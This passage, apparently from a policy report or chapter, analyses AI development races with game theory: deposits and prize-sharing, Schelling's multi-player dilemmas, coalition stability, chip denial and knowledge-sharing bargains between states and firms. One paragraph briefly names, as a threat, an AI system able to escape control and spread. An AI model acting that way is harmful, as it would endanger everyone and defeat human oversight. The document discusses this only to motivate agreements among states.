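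The heads of two leading developers have said that they would. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote an exchange at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, though he doubted that anyone could enforce it. In the model that Fudenberg and Koh build on this, developing the technology creates the danger, and the danger ends when both firms stop. A firm that stops also keeps the profit from what it has already built. Each year of work raises a firm's profit by some percentage and carries some risk of disaster. Once the risk is the larger of the two, say 5% against 4%, a firm whose rival has stopped prefers to stop as well. If each can see at once whether the other has stopped, neither goes past that point, because the first to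 stop knows that the other will follow. (In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can also slow down and resume.)

The cancellation also fails when a second deployer adds risk. In Tan's game the race ends with the first deployment. Suppose instead that the follower can still deploy its own system, which has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Deploying it raises the total risk from 20% to 36%. The additional 16 percentage points add 1.6 to the follower's expected loss when the damage is 10, and 16 when it is 100. The follower can avoid this added loss by abstaining, so the size of the catastrophe affects whether it deploys second. If both will deploy anyway, the size still doesn't affect who goes first, because the total risk is the same in either role.

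Spreading the risk over several systems also has a drawback, because each state then bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. In a variant of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count toward overall safety, as they would if both states ran dangerous tests during the race. With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities unknown, giving both states' precautions equal weight lowers the chosen safety level to 55% of what it would be if only the winner's counted.

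Damage also stops cancelling when a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, but in that case it encourages racing. If the follower gets nothing, the gain from going first increases by D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With damage of 10, a developer that puts its own π at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75 deploys once the system is worth 0.63 instead of 1.25. With damage of 20, it would go first even if the system were worth nothing, to keep the rival from doing so. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Two developers can each believe that they are the safer one, and then the one that fears catastrophe more has the stronger reason to hurry. By the same formula, a developer that thought its rival safer would wait longer, although Tan gives no example of one.

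### Liability and prize-sharing

Private liability falls on the deployer alone, so it doesn't cancel out. Tan proposes that a regulator require a deposit before deployment, held by an independent custodian or tied to a catastrophe bond. If the deposit is P and the deployer loses it when the system turns out to be unsafe, going first is worthwhile only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)P)/((1 − 2S)π). In the illustration, a deposit of 10 raises this threshold from 2.08 to 6.25, the point at which the two players together would gain. If the follower gets nothing, reaching that point takes a deposit of 20, twice the damage to one player, because the deployer's potential loss then has to equal the combined harm to both.

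No developer could post a deposit of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, as Tan concedes, and after the worst outcomes nobody would be left to collect it. Under the practical version of the proposal, developers therefore forfeit the deposit if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster follows. The deposit can then be smaller, because a certain loss of 2 deters a deployer as well as a 20% chance of losing 10, which also costs 2 on average. But the scheme then depends on the certificate, which helps only if inspectors can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. A player that expects lasting dominance might also willingly forfeit the deposit.

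Sharing the prize reduces the reward for going first. As the follower's share S approaches one half, the minimum value at which going first is worthwhile rises without limit. The share that brings this minimum to the joint optimum is (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D), which is 0.4 in the illustration and 0.49 if the damage is 100. Tan suggests sharing the prize through a windfall clause. In the version that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* analyses, firms commit in advance to donate a large part of any extreme profits from AI to good causes.

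Giving a share of the money to the rival narrows the gap between winning and losing twice as much as donating the same share to outsiders, because it makes losing less painful as well as making winning less valuable. If the rival gets nothing directly, the winner would have to give away 80% of the value to have the same effect as sharing 40% with the rival.

Kapelko objects that both remedies need someone to enforce them. A government can hold a company's deposit, and a court can make the company honour a clause. Between states, prize-sharing is least credible where it would matter most, because a winner with the decisive dominance that Tan assumes could refuse to share. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary broker that arranges for developers to share data and computing power, charges a fee on each deal and spends the money on safety research. Developers would use it because finding and policing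 such deals on their own costs more than the fee. But the deals also speed up the race, so the scheme helps only if the research it funds improves safety without making systems more capable. Kapelko treats this separation of safety from capability as an idealisation.

### How many firms, and with what resources

Adding developers beyond two shrinks each one's expected share of the prize but not the damage each would suffer from a catastrophe. Suppose equal firms compete for a prize worth 1, the winner's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a catastrophe does 2 worth of damage to every firm. With four firms, each expects a payoff of 0.9/4 − 0.2, or 0.025. With five, each expects −0.02, so all would be better off if nobody built the system. But a firm that drops out alone still bears the risk from the other four and expects −0.2, so it stays in.

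Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find such a cutoff in a richer model, in which firms also choose how dangerous their systems are. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. The firms' expected payoff from reaching AGI is positive below a critical number of firms and negative above it, but they race even when it is negative. Dziuda told the policy school UChicago Harris (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

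When the same total resources are divided among more firms, each firm moves money from safety to speed, which makes the race faster and more dangerous. In the illustration above, the 10% risk would rise as firms entered, and the expected payoff would turn negative sooner. This agrees with the usual result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, although the mechanism here is each firm's budget rather than a gap in skill.

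Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it makes AGI safer only when the number of firms is below the critical number. Developers in a market with few firms spend enough of the extra money on safety that the system they eventually build is less likely to cause a catastrophe. When there are many firms, the pressure to outpace rivals is strong enough that better-funded firms build a more dangerous system. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues measure danger as the risk once AGI arrives, so a cap on computing power can delay AGI and still make it more dangerous when it comes. Dziuda prefers to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

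In their model, a firm also has a reason to be the first to commit to more safety and less speed. If the commitment is convincing, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A publicly funded project that puts safety first could have a similar effect on private developers, even though it adds a competitor. A company that asks the government to regulate its whole industry may be serving its own interest, because a rule that binds its rivals lets it spend more on safety without falling behind.

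## What changes when a third player enters

A developer that commits to safety may persuade its only rival to slow down too. If it has two rivals, one may follow while the other uses the chance to pull ahead. A third state also makes it harder to tell who cheated, because a state that discovers a secret data centre may not know which of the other two built it. Each victim has a reason to wait for the other to respond, and any two states can combine against the third.

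### The same temptation, a larger loss

Suppose, for illustration, that each player has a stake worth 1. Each player that races increases its own stake by 20% but adds an independent 10% chance of a catastrophe that would destroy every player's stake. When *j* players race, the expected payoff is 1.2 × 0.9^j for each racer and 0.9^j for each player that doesn't race.

A player that switches from restraint to racing multiplies its payoff by 1.2 for the gain and by 0.9 for the added risk, or by 1.08 overall. This leaves it 8% better off no matter how many others race, so every player races.

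| Players, all racing | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.97 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.42 |

If every player holds back, each keeps 1. Racing is a sensible bet for a lone racer, but compared with holding back, each player loses about 3% when two race and 58% when ten do. However many others race, a player still raises its own expected payoff by 8% by joining them. Each player weighs the 10% risk to its own stake and ignores the same risk to everyone else's, so with ten players it ignores nine times as much harm as it counts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra rivals usually raised the danger by making each team less careful. Here the loss grows with the number of racers even though nobody becomes less careful or wins at another's expense.

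An AI race among three or more players is a many-player prisoner's dilemma. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), defines this game and compares it with related ones. Everyone faces the same two choices and the same payoffs. One choice is best for a player whatever the others do, but everyone gains when more of the others make the opposite choice. In the hockey example, players went without helmets because the others did, though one said nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one. The definition also includes a number *k*, which in an AI race is the size of the smallest group whose members do better by restraining together while everyone else races than they would if everyone raced.

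In the illustration, *k* is 2 however many players there are. If two out of ten restrain, the chance of catastrophe falls from 65% to 57%, and the pair expects 0.43 each instead of 0.42. The eight free riders gain much more, with 0.52 each. Although the pair benefits from restraining together, either member could get 0.46 by going back to racing while the other restrains, so each has an incentive to leave.

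A bigger prize makes *k* larger. If racing raised a player's stake by 50% instead of 20%, *k* would be 4. Two or three players would then do better by all racing than by all restraining, so they would face no dilemma. With four players, each would still have reason to race, but if all four did, each would expect 0.98, slightly less than the 1 they could have kept by all restraining.

Schelling also asked whether *k* changes as the number of outsiders grows, using a lighthouse and a whale hunt as contrasting examples. A few shipowners can share the cost of a lighthouse and still benefit overall, no matter how many others use it without paying. But if enough crews hunt whales without limit, no group of whalers gains by restraining itself. The illustration resembles the lighthouse, because each player that stops racing permanently removes its own share of the danger. AI development could be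 closer to whaling if chips and researchers moved from restrained countries to unrestrained ones. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues warn of similar "regulatory flight" by developers to places with lighter rules. A small coalition would then bear the burden of restraint and gain little safety.

### How many others hold back

In the many-player prisoner's dilemma, racing is a player's best choice no matter how many others restrain. Schelling also studied games in which the best choice depends on that number. The next table gives illustrative payoffs for one of ten identical states. A state that restrains gets 9 plus 4 for every other state that restrains, while a state that races gets 20 plus 2 for every other state that restrains.

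| Other states that restrain | Payoff from restraint | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 20 |
| 3 | 21 | 26 |
| 5 | 29 | 30 |
| 6 | 33 | 32 |
| 9 | 45 | 38 |

The game has two stable equilibria, as the trust game does. In one, all ten states race and each gets 20, and in the other, all ten restrain and each gets 45. In either case, no state gains by switching alone. Once six states have firmly committed to restraint, each of the other four does best to join them. With five or fewer, everyone may wait for the others to move first.

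States can gain by restraining together even when their group is too small to tip the rest into restraint. If four of the ten states restrain, each gets 21, compared with 20 when all ten race, while the six outsiders get 28 each. But any one of the four could get 26 by leaving, so members of a group below the tipping point face the same temptation to defect as in a prisoner's dilemma.

With only five states and the same payoffs, each state always does better by racing, because at most four others can restrain. Yet all five would prefer joint restraint, worth 25, to a joint race, worth 20. This is why Schelling called the many-player prisoner's dilemma a "truncated dual equilibrium", a tipping game with too few players to reach the tipping point. In this table, a newcomer that races does not harm the others, but an additional developer of dangerous systems does, so the example does not show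 that the world needs more AI developers.

Real states differ in influence, which can make tipping easier. Schelling treated a player with twice the usual influence, and twice the usual exposure to others' choices, as a coalition of two. Suppose the United States and China each count as three of the ten states in the table. If one restrains alone, it gets 17 instead of 20, so neither wants to go first. If both restrain, each gets 29 even before anyone follows, and the other four states then have a reason to join. The two great powers are therefore in a trust game with each other, and solving it would bring in the rest. The economists Heal and Kunreuther show more generally that when players' choices reinforce one another, a group stuck in a worse equilibrium can tip into one that is better for everyone.

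Tipping depends on what players can see. Schelling's example is the choice between carrying a weapon and going unarmed, which he extends in a note to nations and nuclear weapons. A person might prefer to be armed only if most others are. If the weapons are hidden, nobody knows which side of the tipping point the group is on. Schelling adds that reliable weapons checks could help even where a ban on the weapons is impossible. A public register of large AI training runs might similarly help states that would rather hold back but suspect that most others are racing.

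### Risks set by the least careful player

In the first illustration, the danger depends on total effort, so every player that holds back makes the world a little safer. Other dangers depend on the least careful player, the weakest link, as when one country's failure to control an infection exposes all its neighbours. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished these two cases from a third, in which only the best effort counts. Blomquist and colleagues apply the same division to AI safety. They treat shared standards for assessing systems as a matter of total effort, and unsafe development as a weakest-link problem, since a system built anywhere could put everyone at risk.

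Suppose, for example, that the chance of a catastrophe is 30% if anyone races, no matter how many do, and that racing still adds 20% to a player's stake.

| | All others restrain | At least one other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| **Race** | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The prisoner's dilemma has become a trust game. Nobody wants to break a universal agreement, because the first to do so creates the whole 30% risk. But a partial agreement is now useless, because if nine out of ten states hold back, they face the same 30% risk as with no agreement and have each given up the 20% gain. Schelling's *k*, the smallest number of states that can gain by holding back together, has risen from two to the entire group.

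A player in this game should show restraint if it thinks there is more than a 47% chance that all the others will. With one other player, it needs to be more than 47% sure of that player. With four others who decide independently, it needs to be about 83% sure of each, and with nine, about 92%. Inspectors who are reliable enough for a two-state agreement may therefore not be reliable enough for a ten-state one, even if no state is more tempted to cheat.

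AI probably poses two kinds of risk. Accidents and misuse should become more common as more developers cut corners, whereas a system able to escape control and spread would endanger everyone even if only one developer had built it. For the second kind, the least careful player matters only if it can build such a system. An agreement to prevent that danger therefore has to include every country with the chips needed to build one, but it can leave out most other countries while they lack those chips.

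A third player does little harm when the outcome depends only on the best single effort. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of an advance in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that software behaves as intended. One laboratory could make the discovery and everyone could use it. Each player may still wait for another to fund the work, although a great power might gain enough from the result to fund it alone. Sharing the result is harder because many safety methods also make systems more capable, and a state may not want to give its rivals that improvement.

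### The three-person duel

When a third player enters, two can side against the third, and the sides can change. Suppose any two of three states could pool their computing power, win the race and divide a prize worth 1. A and B agree to take half each. C then offers B 0.6 and keeps 0.4, which leaves both better off. A can reply by offering C an even split. No division of the prize is safe from such offers, because whenever one state has a share, the other two can gain by excluding it and dividing the whole prize between themselves.

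The three-person duel shows how this affects the weak and the strong. Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, traces it to a 1946 puzzle by Clark Kinnaird, in which the contestants fire at one another's balloons. *Quantum two and three person duels* starts from a version in which player A hits one time in three, B hits two times in three and C never misses. Suppose A shoots first, then B, then C, and they keep taking turns until only one is left. Each player wants to be the last one left and knows how well the others shoot.

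If A hits C, B shoots next and has only A to aim at. If A hits B, C kills A at once. So A does best to miss on purpose. B then fires at C, since C would otherwise kill B, the more dangerous of the two opponents. From there, two things can happen:

- B hits C, with probability 2/3. A now shoots first in a duel with B, which A wins with probability 3/7.
- B misses, with probability 1/3. C kills B, and A gets a single shot at C, which succeeds one time in three.

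A, the worst shot, has a (2/3 × 3/7) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 25/63 chance of survival, or about 40%. B's chance is 24/63, or about 38%, and C, the best shot, has a 14/63 chance, or about 22%. A's chance would have been 31% if A had aimed at C instead, and 26% if A had aimed at B.

The duel suggests why a weaker AI power might stay out of a quarrel between the leaders, or even prefer that it continue. It also suggests that an obvious lead is dangerous, because it gives the others a common target. They remain allies only while the leader is ahead, so a promise between two laggards to share power after overtaking it deserves little trust.

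Part of A's advantage comes from the shooting order. If C shoots first, C kills B, and A survives only one time in three. In the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's version, where A shoots first and B second, the weakest player also often has the best chance, though not always. If the players cared only about their own survival, all three could miss on purpose forever.

The duel analogy also leaves out what makes AI unusual, so it is better evidence about rivalry than about restraint. A bullet hits one person, but an AI catastrophe could kill the player that stood aside as well as the two that fought. A state that sits out a race falls further behind, but a duellist who holds fire does not, because nobody's aim improves. The duellists also can't make agreements or inspect each other's guns, as states could under an AI treaty.

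### Do larger numbers help or hurt?

A third player can make cooperation easier if states care about their rank. Many realists, who explain world politics through competition for power, think a state may refuse a profitable deal if its partner would profit more. Suppose each state subtracts some fraction of its rival's payoff from its own. In the trust game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a fraction above one third makes racing the best reply to restraint, which turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

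Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that concerns about relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but finds that they matter less when there are more than two competitors. They also matter much less if the game was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. Suppose A and B can make a deal that gives A 1 and B 2, and each state cares only about the difference between its own gain and the average gain of all the others. With no other states, A scores −1 and refuses. With three outsiders who gain nothing, the others' average gain is 0.5, so A scores 0.5 and accepts, because its lead over the outsiders outweighs its shortfall against B.

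This works for a deal whose benefits stay with the partners, such as an exchange of safety-testing methods. It works less well for a pause, which also protects outsiders. If each of the three outsiders gains 2 from A and B's pause, the average goes back to 2 and A's score to −1. A project summary in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, reports a similar objection from a master's dissertation. The dissertation found Snidal's conclusions wrong for public goods when many actors care about both absolute and relative gains. The summary is a weak source, but restraint in AI development is largely a public good, and the arithmetic supports the objection.

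In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Joseph Grieco objects that Snidal's choice of assumptions lets him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it, and Snidal answers with a further proof that does not depend on those assumptions. In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (2003), Mosher argues that states compare percentage gains, and that new states usually appear when an old one breaks up. Under Mosher's assumptions, the fear of falling behind can keep blocking cooperation as the number of states grows. New AI developers sometimes appear in a similar way, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, but others do not split off from an existing developer.

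Larger numbers are also likely to cause practical problems. The first that Oye (1985) gives in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* is that common interests become harder to identify. Only two governments had to understand each other in the Cuban missile crisis, whereas in July 1914 many more had to work out who mattered, what each wanted and what would satisfy them all. The number of pairwise relationships to manage also grows faster than the number of players, from one with two players to ten with five and 45 with ten.

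A larger group is also more likely to include a state that cares little about the future, cannot control its own agencies or misreads what the others do. If each member has a 5% chance of being such a state, the chance of at least one is about 10% in a pair and about 40% in a group of ten. Where the risk to everyone depends on the least careful player, one such state may be enough to make that risk high.

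Oye's last reason is that a threat to retaliate against cheating becomes hard to direct at the cheater alone, because renewed racing also hurts the members that complied. *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (Axelrod and Keohane, 1985) likewise lists the number of players as one of the three main influences on cooperation, along with common interests and expectations about the future. But Barrett, in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, finds that three countries can be too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 are few enough on others.

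Governments can respond by negotiating in smaller groups. Oye points out that this usually reduces the gains and does not suit every problem. A country can lower tariffs for just one partner, but a single supplier outside an embargo can give the target country the technology that everyone else withholds. An AI agreement has the same weakness if one outsider can sell the restricted chips or build the forbidden system. Common rules can help a larger group cooperate. During the Cold War, Western governments and Japan kept a shared list of goods that members should not sell to the Soviet Union. The list defined violations in advance, so members did not need to retaliate over sales of anything else.

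### Companies inside the state

Every state in these games is itself a group of players. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam called international bargaining a two-level game because negotiators deal both with a foreign government and with legislators, companies and voters at home. He called all the agreements that would win approval at home a government's win-set. Two governments can make a lasting deal only where their win-sets overlap.

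Suppose Washington could win domestic approval for any cap on training runs between 50 and 80 units of computing power, and Beijing for any cap between 30 and 60. They can agree on anything from 50 to 60. If American developers persuade enough senators to reject every cap below 55, the range shrinks to between 55 and 60, and the American negotiators get a looser cap than they might have had to accept. If the senators reject everything below 65, no deal is possible. Domestic opposition can therefore get a negotiator better terms, but too much of it prevents an agreement. In the United States, relatively little opposition may be enough to block a treaty, since ratification needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

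After a country approves an agreement, its developers still have to comply. If each of five developers has an independent 95% chance of obeying a cap, there is a 77% chance that all five will. With five developers in each of two countries, the chance that all ten will is 60%. Putnam distinguished a government that breaks its word by choice from one that cannot deliver what it promised. A foreign government sees the same forbidden training run in both cases and may respond the same way.

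Domestic interests can also make it harder for a state to respond well to a rival's behaviour. Oye observes that a fixed policy wins domestic support more easily than one that changes with what the rival does, and that arms suppliers resist cancelling a weapon even when the other side has cancelled its own. A developer that has spent billions on a data centre would have similar reasons to oppose leaving it idle in return for a concession from Beijing.

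A government that can control its companies has a great advantage over them because it can take into account the harm they do to one another. In the section's first illustration, each of five companies gains 8% by racing. But if all five race, each keeps only 71% of what it would keep if all held back, so a government that decided for all five and cared equally about their stakes would restrain them whatever foreigners did. This assumes there is no prize for beating another country.

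Companies that try to agree on restraint among themselves may break the law. Competition law is designed to keep firms in a prisoner's dilemma over prices, because customers gain when no firm can trust its rivals to keep prices high. Schelling noted that people who organise to escape such a dilemma may be conspirators building a monopoly. To a customer, an agreement among AI developers to delay better products can look much like an agreement to restrict supply.

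Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let developers discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. Chatbot subscribers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

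The lawsuit exposes a conflict between game theory and competition law. In a trust game, a public promise to slow down if rivals do the same could move developers to the better equilibrium, but a plaintiff can present that promise as an offer to collude. Firms that each slow down for their own reasons make no illegal agreement, but they also don't get the assurance that rivals will slow down too, which would make it safe for them to do so.

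A formal exemption would remove much of this risk but make it easier for developers to disguise an ordinary cartel as a safety measure. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with one another. It would also give the US government something it could credibly promise the Chinese government.

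## Which states join an agreement and which stay outside

A government that can restrain its own developers must still decide whether to promise that restraint to other states. Economists who study environmental treaties treat joining as a separate game, which states play before anyone can cheat. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) notes that a state decides whether to join at the start, then decides every day whether to comply.

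### Why a coalition of ten stops at four

Suppose there are ten identical states. Restraint takes 1 from a state's payoff and adds 0.3 to every state's payoff, including its own. A state that shows restraint alone loses 0.7, so without an agreement all ten race and each gets 0. If all ten showed restraint, each would get 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2.

Each state first decides whether to join. The members then do whatever is best for them as a group, and the outsiders race. If *m* members restrain, each gets 0.3*m* − 1 and each outsider gets 0.3*m*. Three members wouldn't restrain, because each would get −0.1. Restraint benefits the members only if there are at least four of them.

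A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider gains by joining (external stability).

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | none left | 2.7 |

The coalition of four is the only one that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop restraining themselves and the leaver's payoff falls from 0.2 to 0. An outsider that joined the four would get 0.5 instead of 1.2. In any larger coalition, the remaining members keep restraining themselves after one leaves, so the leaver gains 1 by ending its own restraint, loses only 0.3 in safety, and ends up 0.7 better off.

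This is the simplest version of a result that the economist Scott Barrett published in 1994. The stable number is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by the benefit to each state, which is 1/0.3 here. Schelling called this number *k*. In his game, members of a group that size still wanted to leave because the others were assumed to keep restraining, but here they stay because a departure ends the agreement.

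Barrett's model has a more discouraging implication, which appears when the benefit changes and the cost stays at 1.

| Benefit to each state | Stable coalition | Total gain from it | Total gain if all ten restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.12 | 9 | 1.8 | 2 |

Nearly all states join an agreement when there is little to gain from cooperating, but very few join when there is a lot to gain. A treaty with many signatures may therefore require little of its members.

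Coalitions also stay small when states choose how much to do, not just whether to act. Harstad reports that at most three countries join in a standard model of this kind. Suppose each unit of restraint adds 1 to every state's payoff, and a state that does *x* units loses *x*²/2. A state on its own chooses one unit. Members of a coalition of *m* states count the benefit to all members, so each chooses *m* units. With ten states, a member of a coalition of four gets 14 but could get 15.5 by leaving, because the other three would still do three units each. A member of a coalition of three gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves. If all ten joined, each would get 50, but a single leaver would get 81.5.

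### When only a few states matter

Two features of AI affect a state's incentive to join an agreement, in opposite directions. One capable outsider can undo what the members achieve, so a partial agreement is worth less. But very few states are capable, so any one of them that leaves is more likely to bring the agreement down.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated in November 2025 how much time different coalitions would buy. An American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause, if nobody enforced it elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next developer did. (They add that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence.)

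Suppose each year of delay is worth 0.4 to the United States and to China, and each loses 1 by pausing. If the United States paused alone, the delay would be half a year and it would get 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. If both paused, the delay would be two years and each would get 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. If they also kept chips from everyone else, so that the next developer needed five years, each would get 2.0 − 1 = 1.0. In this example, the two leaders gain from an agreement only if it also slows the outsiders.

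The two-member agreement would then be stable, though, because if either member left, the other would be back to six months of delay and would resume development too. The leaver would lose 1.0 and gain nothing. Barrett's four out of ten is a poor outcome because the other six states free-ride. If that example had only four capable states, the stable coalition would include all of them. This argument assumes that the others see a state leave and can respond in time, which a breakout would prevent.

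A coalition could plausibly deny advanced chips to outsiders because so few companies supply them. According to MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work, American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the fast memory these chips need. ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines. A coalition that included China, the United States and its close allies could therefore cut off everyone else. An outsider's existing chips would also wear out and become obsolete.

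States outside an agreement can do harm without building a dangerous system themselves. According to MIRI, a member might hide forbidden research in an outside country, researchers might move there, and companies there could undercut rivals that pay to comply. Members would also have to monitor every outsider, which is most expensive at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the cost.

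### Waiting until enough states have joined

States can write a treaty so that it takes effect only after a set number of them have ratified it. In theory, requiring all ten states to join solves the free-rider problem completely. A state that refuses gets 0 instead of 2.0, because the treaty then binds nobody. Signing also carries no risk, since a state that signs alone owes nothing.

If an agreement needs all ten states to take effect, nine signatories have a reason to drop that rule when the last state holds out. They would get 1.7 each by going ahead without that state, and 0 by keeping the rule. The last state expects them to change the rule, so it stays outside and gets 2.7. A minimum of ten is credible only if the nine would really abandon the agreement. A minimum of four is credible because three members would lose by going ahead without a fourth.

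A demand for full membership is much more believable when the danger depends on the least careful player. In the earlier example, a single racer creates the whole 30% risk, so a state does better to race once anyone else does. If one state refuses to join, the others therefore have good reason to call off the agreement. The refuser would then get 0.84 instead of 1.00, so it joins. Since only states with enough chips matter here, an AI treaty might require ratification by states that together hold a set share of the world's advanced chips, such as 95%.

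Naming the states that must ratify a treaty gives each of them a veto over it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by three nuclear powers and any 40 other states, and it came into force within two years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, and several of them never ratified it, so it has never come into force.

Harstad describes a subtler way to discourage states from staying out, which depends on the length of the agreement. Countries that expect to renegotiate soon invest too little in green technology, because a country that can cut emissions cheaply will be asked to cut more. Short agreements are therefore worse for everyone, including outsiders. A coalition that includes most countries prefers a long agreement, but one with many absentees may choose a short one in the hope that the absentees will join the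 next. A state that stays out therefore risks causing the coalition to choose a short agreement. In the ten-state example, a state would no longer gain by leaving a full coalition if the switch to a short agreement lowered its payoff by more than 0.7. The threat is credible because members choose the short agreement in their own interest. It is less certain to work for AI, because the prospect of early renegotiation would have to discourage something outsiders value, such as investment in safety research.

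### Penalties for staying out

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a different remedy for climate agreements, the climate club. Members adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus simulated 15 regions with tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, the only stable outcome was very little climate action. Small tariffs held a large coalition together, but they worked less well as the carbon price rose, because joining then cost more.

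In the ten-state example, suppose every member imposes a penalty of 0.12 on every outsider. An outsider that joins loses a net 0.7 but avoids the penalties. With four members, the penalties total 0.48, so it stays out. With six, they total 0.72, so it joins, and then the others do too. A state that left the full coalition would gain 0.7 but lose 1.08 in penalties from the other nine, so none leaves. The coalition is therefore stable at four members and at ten, and moving from four to ten requires bringing in two more states that would rather wait.

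A modest agreement needs smaller penalties to keep states from leaving. Suppose the ten states restrain half as much and give up only a quarter as much, because they begin with the easiest measures. Each state's restraint is now worth 0.15 to each of the ten, and the state gives up 0.25 to provide it, so leaving gains a state 0.1 instead of 0.7. If all ten joined, each would get 1.25, less than the 2.0 from full restraint but more than the average of 0.8 when four restrain fully and six do nothing. Harstad notes a similar finding for climate treaties, where shallow agreements can attract more participants. With AI, half the restraint may bring much less than half the safety if safety depends on whether anyone crosses a particular capability threshold.

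Members must also find the penalties worth imposing. A large importer may gladly impose a tariff because it can earn money from it. Refusing to sell chips costs the seller revenue, and each member would prefer that the others bear that cost. A club can discourage this by treating any member that supplies outsiders as an outsider itself. But trade penalties are unlikely to persuade a great power to join if it thinks AI will determine who dominates the world, and the members may depend on its market more than it depends on theirs. Clubs are better suited to adding states after the first two have joined than to recruiting those two.

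### Paying states to join

Members can also pay outsiders to join. When a fifth state joins the original four, it raises each member's payoff by 0.3, or 1.2 in total, and needs a payment of only 0.7 to be no worse off than before. If four committed members paid all six outsiders 0.7 each, the newcomers would end up with 2.7 each and the four with 0.95 each, up from 0.2.

This result depends on the four states being committed, because each would rather receive money than pay it. If one of them left the full coalition, it would also get 2.7. A core that pays everyone else therefore holds together only if its own members can't leave without ending the agreement, which is roughly the position of the United States and China.

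A benefit that only members receive, such as access to computing power, is easier to sustain than cash. If it is worth more than 0.7 a year and stops when a state leaves, it has the same effect as a penalty. For most states a small sum would be enough, since a country with no leading AI developer gives up little by promising not to build a superintelligence. Mainly, it would have to accept inspections and lose the business it might have won by hosting foreign developers' data centres.

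### Knowledge in return for restraint

Payment works badly between a leader and its closest rival. If the leader pays all at once, the rival can take the money and keep racing. If it pays yearly, its lead grows while the rival is paused, until the rival can no longer catch up and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The rival can foresee this, so it refuses the offer.

Stafford and Trager (2022) show in *The IAEA Solution* that sharing knowledge can secure an agreement when payment cannot. In their model, two competitors accumulate knowledge. Every advance brings some benefit, but some new technologies turn out to harm both sides, and whoever first reaches a "transformative" AI gains a great deal while the other loses. Research is uncertain, so nobody knows when the race will end. The laggard can agree not to pursue one kind of technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries.

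For example, suppose the leader is at level 100, the laggard is at 80, and each could advance by 10 a year. If the laggard stops in return for money, the gap grows from 20 to 50 in three years. If the leader instead shares whatever it discovered at least two years ago, the laggard stays 20 behind. The laggard could still race if the leader stopped sharing, and that possibility keeps the leader sharing. The two sides also avoid paying for the same research twice, and the laggard doesn't have to repeat the leader's mistakes.

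Whether a bargain is possible depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. When early advances are valuable and the prize for finishing first is large, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to make an offer, but not so close that it would rather try to win. When early advances bring little, a leader may be able to persuade a rival that is far behind to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager also find that bargains can survive when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

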